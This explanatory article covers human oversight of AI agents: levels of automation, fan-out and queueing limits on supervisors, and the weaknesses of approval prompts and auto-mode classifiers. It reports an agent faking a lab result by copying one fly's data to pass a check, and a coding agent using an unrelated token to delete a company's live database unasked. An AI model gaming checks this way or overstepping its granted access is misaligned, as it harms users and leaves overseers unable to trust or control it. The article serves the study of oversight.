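# Human oversight of, and coordination with, AI agents that act faster than people can follow

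## Operators, agents and the systems they share

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that plans and acts by itself, closely enough to notice its failures and respond to them. Much of the thinking behind it was developed decades before such software existed, in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

When someone on a ship operates a mechanical arm on the seabed, the arm copies the person's movements of a handle. If the gripper slips off a bolt, the operator sees it or feels it through the handle and corrects it with the next hand movement. By contrast, a developer might type one sentence asking a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent reads a dozen files, forms a theory of the fault, edits three of the files, runs the test, drops its theory and edits again. The developer chooses none of these steps, may not see them, and gets back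 a result and perhaps a very long log.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that receives a goal and carries out its own sequence of actions through software tools or machines. There is no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of competing criteria, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. The important change for the supervisor is what *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes as the delegation of discretion. People have always handed actions over to tools, but the user of an agent also hands over the judgement about which procedure to follow. The *operator* is the person responsible for supervising such a system and stepping in when it fails.

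Operators and agents are part of a *socio-technical system*, the people, organisations and machines whose joint behaviour produces an outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example. Software marks possible bleeding on head scans, radiologists read the marks and decide quickly, and clinical protocols shape what happens next. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the software's behaviour oversee this work. The paper defines oversight as deliberate, so someone must hold the role, with training and a place in the organisation, rather than just happen to be nearby. People can also be an agent's peers or bystanders, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out, and their role affects what they can see and have to answer for. Some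 failures cannot be attributed to any single part of the system; the classic case is what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Some agents must also work with people they never met in training, a problem researchers call zero-shot coordination.

### The ten-level scale

Long before language models, engineers called the developer's position *supervisory control*. A machine with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the idea for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the press of a button, a supervised arm of that period could take a nut off a bolt by turning it, pulling, measuring the resistance, and turning again until the nut came free. The operator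 had entered each of those steps beforehand, which a developer does not do for a coding agent.

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. The version most people quote comes from a later paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
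|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
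| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Time is part of the description of level 6 only. At level 5 the machine waits for as long as the person takes, and from level 7 upwards it does not wait.

A single rating can't show that a system automates some functions more than others, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A bank's fraud filter might rate near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing information while a clerk still makes every decision to block a card.

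Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why the split is useful. It reads and interprets files largely on its own, so it sits high on the scale for gathering and analysing information, but it shares the deciding with the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, using a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

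The level for acting depends on a setting, described on the product's documentation page, Anthropic's *permission modes*. In manual mode (level 5), the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A mode for accepting edits (roughly level 7) lets the agent change files in the working directory and leaves the user to review the changes afterwards, although the agent still asks before riskier actions. In plan mode, the agent normally investigates and proposes, and cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks, for example, actions that go beyond the request or that hostile text seems to have prompted.

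Auto mode fits poorly on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the scale assumes two parties, a person and a computer, and auto mode adds a third that can veto actions. Based on what the user has to do, auto mode belongs at level 7 or 8. But it looks more like level 5 if the test is whether anything checks an action before it runs, except that a machine gives the approval instead of a person. Anthropic warns that the mode reduces prompts but does not guarantee safety.

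Newer schemes start from the user's role instead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, with the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (In that paper, "operator" means only a user who directs everything the agent does.) The paper puts the coding agent Devin at the approver level, where the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts these five levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels of its own but still relates each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's older scale.

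### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents mostly use coarser terms than the ten-level scale. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The first arrangement ends at level 5 of the scale and the second starts at level 6. A Claude Code user can move from the first to the second with a few keystrokes, by switching from manual to auto mode.

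"Over the loop" is more confusing because writers use it in two ways. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats it as another name for "on the loop" in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), giving the example of a driver who adjusts a navigation system's route during the trip. DPEX Network's *Part I*, an article on the limits of human-in-the-loop oversight, reserves the phrase for governance and oversight of the system as a whole. The two terms are worth keeping separate because they describe different work. A company administrator who disables auto mode for every developer is over the loop in DPEX's sense, and may never review an individual action. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from two slower layers, one in which developers follow the system's behaviour across many cases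 and retrain or redesign it, and another in which compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts.

All these labels describe a person's position relative to the system. A person in any of these positions may still be unable to do anything useful, for either of two quite different reasons.

### Too fast to stop, or too hard to judge

One reason is that the agent acts before the person can respond. The ride-hailing company Grab, a case in the PDPC framework, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. A dispatcher could judge any one of them, but not all of them at less than 12 milliseconds each, so Grab took people out of the loop and reviews the model's performance instead. Grab also reasoned that a poor allocation seldom puts anyone's life at risk, and its decision would have been much harder to defend otherwise.

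The other reason is that the person does not understand the action well enough to judge it, even with time to spare. Passi and Singh report an example from a computational biology laboratory, where an agent is asked to label each video frame of a walking fly's leg as planted or swinging. The data may pass between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label can shift by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so someone could study it for hours and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a person has to know that the two languages count differently and that the data passed between them.

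People often treat the gap in speed and the gap in understanding as one problem. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that autonomous systems act faster than people react and are often difficult to understand, and conclude that direct supervision is impossible. That may be true where both gaps exist, but the remedies have little in common. A pause before each action would help the dispatcher, at least for a handful of trips, but would do nothing for the fly labels. A clear explanation of each trip allocation would not help someone who had only 12 milliseconds to read it.

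The gaps can also widen each other. An agent is, in effect, much faster for a person who needs ten minutes to understand a step than for one who needs ten seconds.

### Four conditions for oversight

The main contribution of Passi and Singh's July 2026 primer is a list of what an overseer needs. *Knowledge* means a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. *Observation* means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use, as well as its final output. *Control* means being able to limit its tools and data, require confirmation for some actions and forbid others. *Timely intervention* means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its actions, before errors compound.

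Intervention depends on the other three. In the agent systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because they could interrupt or take over at any point. Passi and Singh answer that a pause button helps only a person who can tell what the agent has done and when to press the button.

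Their fieldwork followed biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary laboratory tasks. The team sets repeatable tasks, runs the agents without watching them continuously, then reviews the outputs, logs and failures. In one task, the agent had recordings of fruit flies walking while a small light went on and off, and had to compare their speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent instead duplicated the data from one heavily labelled fly to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the number.

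Observation can fail even when the log is complete. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, received a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, so a person would need to read for about half an hour to check a one-line answer.

This evidence illustrates the four conditions but doesn't test them, because nobody compared overseers who had all four with overseers who lacked one. The people in the laboratory were also specialists, looking for agents' mistakes on benchmark tasks after the runs had ended. An ordinary user with a deadline has less of all four. Still, other researchers who approach the problem differently arrive at much the same requirements. Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to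 act on it. Mirsky and colleagues argue that referring a decision to a person achieves little if the person lacks context, time or expertise. People in that position can become what Passi and Singh, using an established term, call "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame than to prevent harm.

### How long agents now run unattended

The most detailed public figures are for Claude Code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn, measured from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. In a later analysis covering the period up to April 2026, Anthropic found that each instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.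 The share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

In the February data, newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be right, but the rate is per turn, so it could also be higher because experienced users set longer tasks, which would give them more occasions to interrupt in each turn.

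The evidence on agents outside Claude Code is less precise. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made those classifications from individual calls, without seeing the customers' wider systems. Human involvement was lower for complex work, at 67% of calls, than for the simplest tasks, at 87%.

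The share of unattended work is probably now well above these February figures. When Anthropic collected them, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* noted that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions started by default in auto mode, which does not ask users to approve each step, though organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still started in manual mode.

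Some developers have gone further. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the software engineer Osmani, describes set-ups in which a coordinating program takes tasks from a backlog or schedule and assigns them to several agents, and a person steps in only when something fails. The Claude Code studies cannot show how common this is. The later one covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity.

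## How much time a person has, and how many agents one person can supervise

The longer an agent runs unattended, the more its supervisor depends on getting back to it before a mistake does damage. To prevent the damage, somebody has to notice a sign of trouble, work out what is causing it, choose a response and carry it out. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the times add up. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of a failure and the moment after which nobody can prevent its harm. Intervention therefore works only if

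time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

One slow step can use up all the time a person has to stop a failure. Suppose someone checks an agent's log every ten minutes. A failure can start at any point between checks, so it goes unnoticed for five minutes on average. If the person has four minutes from the start of the failure to stop it, they will be too late six times in ten, even if they can diagnose the problem and stop the agent instantly once they look.

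The time a person has to intervene depends more on the system than on the person. In some automated trading it is a fraction of a second, while a file store that lets users undo a deletion may give them days. Rate limits give people more time, and stop mechanisms let them act faster.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live customer database, according to a post its founder wrote the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command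 to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The command took nine seconds to delete a storage volume that held the database and its backups. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Railway's API did not require confirmation.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick by most standards but more than sixty times longer than the deletion took. A person may have had somewhat longer than nine seconds to intervene, because the search for a token was arguably the first sign of trouble, and Crane does not say when it began. Still, that person would have had to be watching at that moment and to understand why the search mattered.

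Several causes of the loss had nothing to do with how quickly anyone reacted. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and led users towards the broadest kind. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so one command removed both. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but a deletion through the API ran at once.

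At first PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. Railway, which also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, then recovered the rest. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that both companies confirm the recovery and that it took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive and Crane were in contact. So the data could still be recovered two days later, although Crane had no way of knowing that. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

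On the Saturday morning after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The data was recovered on Sunday, too late to prevent this disruption. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Crane's ten minutes would have fallen well within that delay.

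### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

A supervisor with several agents has to divide the same attention among them. The number that one person can handle is called *fan-out*, and the usual formula for it comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. This is its *neglect time*. The *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up the person's interaction time once per cycle of neglect and interaction, so the number of robots that fit into one person's time is

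fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

A coding agent that works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention takes up one sixth of a person's time, so one person can supervise six such agents. The "plus one" is the agent that has the person's attention while the other five run.

If the agent works ten times faster on the same tasks, it needs attention after one minute, the person still takes two minutes to give it, and fan-out drops to 1.5. The person can keep one such agent going but does not have time for a second.

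The amount of supervised work stays the same because each interaction takes two minutes, so the person gets through 30 an hour in both cases. Beyond this point, a faster agent adds nothing unless each interaction becomes shorter or covers more work. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the reverse effect in robots. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, but the robot then takes longer to reach its target.

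Covering more work per interaction also has a drawback, because a longer neglect time can require a longer interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and then runs alone for a long time. Writing the instructions might take so long that the person has less free time than before. Something similar could happen with a coding agent that works for an hour and returns thousands of changed lines to review.

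Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated search robots and found that neglect time was hard to measure. They first left robots alone and timed how long the robots kept making progress. This consistently overestimated how long people left them alone in practice. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood then measured how long a robot stayed active between commands in actual use. By the same reasoning, how long an AI agent can run unaided is a poor guide to how many agents one person will be able to supervise.

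### Time spent waiting

The basic formula assumes that an agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the ten-minute agent waits an average of two minutes before getting its two minutes of attention, fan-out drops from 6 to 3.5. An agent waits either because the person is busy with another agent or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help.

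Cummings and Mitchell measured how long problems waited for an operator's attention. In their study, 12 people, most of them military personnel or reserve officers in training, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Problems waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed them. Once the operator turned to a problem, dealing with it took 81.5 seconds. Noticing a problem therefore took about three times as long as diagnosing it, deciding what to do and acting combined.

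Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The drop was smallest when the software armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting at both workloads tested.

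### The reviewer's queue

Even a reviewer who notices everything will build up a queue, and it grows much faster than the workload. Suppose agents send requests to one reviewer at random times, and a review takes two minutes on average but varies randomly. The reviewer can handle 30 an hour. The standard queueing formula for this case is

average wait = share of time busy / (reviews possible per hour − requests per hour).

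At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 8 minutes. At 29 requests an hour, the average wait is 58 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 21 | 70% | under 5 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Waits grow because the reviewer has less spare time to clear a backlog. At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer has about 12 spare minutes per hour, but at 29 only two, so the effects of one busy spell last for hours. These waits are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty each morning would not reach the 58-minute average wait within a working day. At 30 requests an hour or more, the queue keeps growing and the wait has no stable average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average waits would be half as long.

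A fixed team of agents is easier to manage than this open stream of requests, because an agent waiting for review sends no new ones. If six agents worked for random times averaging ten minutes, and reviews took random times averaging two minutes, the person would be busy about 81% of the time. Each request would wait just under three minutes, and about one of the six agents would be idle in the queue at any moment. The person would get the full benefit of six agents only if they finished in perfect rotation.

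Supervisors also need some spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, a workload that looks manageable in the table.

When a human is in the loop, a long queue mostly delays the work, because the agent waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps acting while its warning is in the queue, so the wait reduces the time the person has to intervene.

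### What the formulas leave out

Switching from one agent to another also takes time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows, so interaction time is not really constant. Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure reorientation time separately but could not, because mouse clicks show when someone selects a drone but not when they have understood its situation.

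The formulas also assume that agents fail independently. Six coding agents that use the same login can all stop at once when it expires. If a person needs two minutes to get each one working again, the last waits ten minutes for attention, although the average workload looks the same. Agents can also create problems for one another, for instance by editing the same file. In both fan-out and the queue, an interaction ends when the time is up, whether or not the person made the right decision.

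### How many agents people manage in practice

In *ParallelPilot*, the most recent study with AI agents, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that developers manage fewer than six at once. The researchers interviewed 14 experienced developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. The developers most commonly ran three sessions at a time. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. A developer with five or six sessions reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which is consistent with being at full capacity. Developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the fastest response. One returned to a session and could neither remember nor find the agent's instructions.

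Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that need attention. They gave 16 developers 20 minutes to do six small programming jobs with the tool and 20 minutes to do another six without it. The tool raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25, and the number of jobs completed per minute by 63%. It did not significantly improve the developers' sense of control or their reported success in redirecting an agent. The study left out reviewing and merging code, which would have added to the interaction time, so these numbers are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work.

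Reading speed helps explain why one person can supervise so few agents. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than a person can read, and anyone running three has to leave most of the output unread.

Physical robots may need much less attention. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured one robot learning four handling tasks and estimated that an operator shared by ten such robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. From these figures, the basic fan-out formula would allow one operator over 30 robots on the most demanding task and over 100 on the least demanding. But nobody ran ten robots together, and according to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they wait.

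A person's capacity also depends on what they were doing a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms in which one drone vanished, then asked for its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more at once. People also tended to rate a swarm that had just shrunk as at least as demanding as one of the same size that had not changed. Spotting a missing drone is a narrow task that software could do in practice, but an operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's agents faces a similar jump, which a formula based on averages cannot represent.

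The highest number is 100 robots of various kinds, which one person supervised in field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, according to a 2023 report by Adams and colleagues cited in *GURU* (2026). US civil aviation rules allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* proposes that the person set goals and limits, authorise certain actions and handle exceptions, while the aircraft handle navigation and coordination themselves. This reduces the number of interactions, but the person knows less about each aircraft when an exception arises.

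### One minute in a Patriot battery

In air defence, an approaching missile limits how long the crew has to decide, which puts pressure on them to fire. The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot in Iraq in 2003, a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war. On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot.

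The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The F/A-18C incident involved a different fault. When several Patriot radars near each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track.

Both shootdowns happened with a human in the loop. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the crews had the final decision to fire and trusted incorrect signals from their equipment. According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the battery crew had about one minute to decide. That was enough time to fire or hold fire, but very little time to question a classification, especially when the system's means of telling friend from foe was itself unreliable and a real missile would arrive while the crew was still checking.

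More time might not have been enough. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes had four minutes between the first radar contact with an Iranian airliner and the decision to fire. Altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. Investigators have proposed several explanations, including stress and a mix-up of track numbers. One problem was that the display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic themselves during a battle.

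The Patriot already had trouble identifying friendly aircraft before 2003. A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the system's performance in 2005 found that the problem had come up in training exercises, when people had much longer than a minute to deal with it.

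## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide, but a developer who approves an agent's actions one by one has no such deadline, because the agent waits. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending data to a website. If no existing rule permits it, the developer sees a prompt with the command and answers yes or no. The action then runs, or the agent receives a refusal. This prevents harm only if the developer reads the prompt and can tell from it what the action will do.

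Many people approve an agent's permission requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how carefully people read.

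Reading the prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products are single-line raw commands like this one, which give people less information than any other form of approval.

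### Why people miss rare dangers

People can easily miss even a clear warning sign when almost everything before it was harmless. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Over a two-hour watch, they detected far fewer jumps after the first half-hour, and their detection rate then fell more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

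An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, unlike Mackworth's double jump, which was gone in a moment. Visual search is a closer comparison, because people look at an image for as long as they like before saying whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment with artificial baggage images in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this *low-prevalence effect*.

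People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they start to demand more evidence before saying that a target is there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people demanded, but no reliable change in how well they could tell the difference. So a developer who approves a command that deletes a database might have recognised the danger immediately if asked about that command alone.

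The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most images had no target, so most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Developers get similar feedback each time they approve a command and nothing breaks. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than one in a hundred, and dangerous commands are probably rarer than that.

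*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts to reduce the effect. Slowing people down didn't work, and neither did adding a second reviewer. The only attempt that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches of rare ones, but it also produced more false alarms. For coding agents, this would mean planting fake dangerous prompts among the real ones.

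People also check less when a machine has been dependable and they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the gauges for faults. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they monitored well in both cases. Few developers sit and do nothing else while an agent works, and some are supervising several more. (Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, is a related problem, but a permission prompt usually recommends nothing.)

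### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the test. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

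The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the drop could arise because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, although the vigilance and search experiments also give reason to expect a drop.

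The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved. It missed 116, of which people refused six, so having a tester check everything it passed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit those within the project, without a check by the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. A fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about only the flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user.

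### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

The 89% means little without the share of safe actions that the classifier also blocks, because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100% in Anthropic's experiment. The August article doesn't give that share. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff and found that it blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of safe actions, so adding the second pass reduced interruptions but increased misses.

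An independent test found much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests that left some limits unstated. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. It didn't specify whose files, but the benchmark allowed deleting only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the benchmark's limits and blocked 19 of the 52 that were allowed. Competitors' checkers missed a larger share of the unauthorized actions, with OpenAI's Codex approving 78 of 84 and Qwen Code 28 of 35.

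To see what such rates mean, suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions run | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at the average rate in Anthropic's experiment | 1.4 | 8.6 | about 300 |
| Classifier, at Anthropic's rates | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Classifier, at the rates of Yang and colleagues | 4.6 | 5.4 | about 3,650 |

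The first row assumes that people reject 3% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do. Many of those rejections are probably corrections of steps the user didn't want, so they shouldn't all be counted as errors. The time required is a bigger problem. At five seconds a prompt, a person would spend almost 14 hours answering all 10,000 and would stop one or two of the ten dangerous actions. At the 5% rate after 50 prompts, the expected number stopped is 0.5.

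In the second row, about four in five of the classifier's blocks are false alarms. That is tolerable because the agent can usually just try again without affecting the user. However, the row combines two tests of different versions, and the safe actions came from Anthropic's employees, whose work may suit the classifier unusually well.

The third row is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because Yang and colleagues used requests that were vague about the limits they tested, and because an action can be out of bounds without being dangerous. But on a separate set of tasks where every action was authorised, the checker still blocked about 12%, which would be roughly 1,200 safe actions in 10,000.

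They also showed that a catch rate can be misleading by itself. When they replaced the checker's model with a stronger one, the checker missed one of 24 out-of-bounds actions instead of 10. But the stronger model had refused to give a verdict in every case that reached the second pass, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In the other set of tasks, the number of authorised actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

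### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The same article reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This commercial interest is a reason to read the results carefully, but the more serious problem is that the testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely. Someone with a live customer database would probably catch more than the 13.6% that the testers caught.

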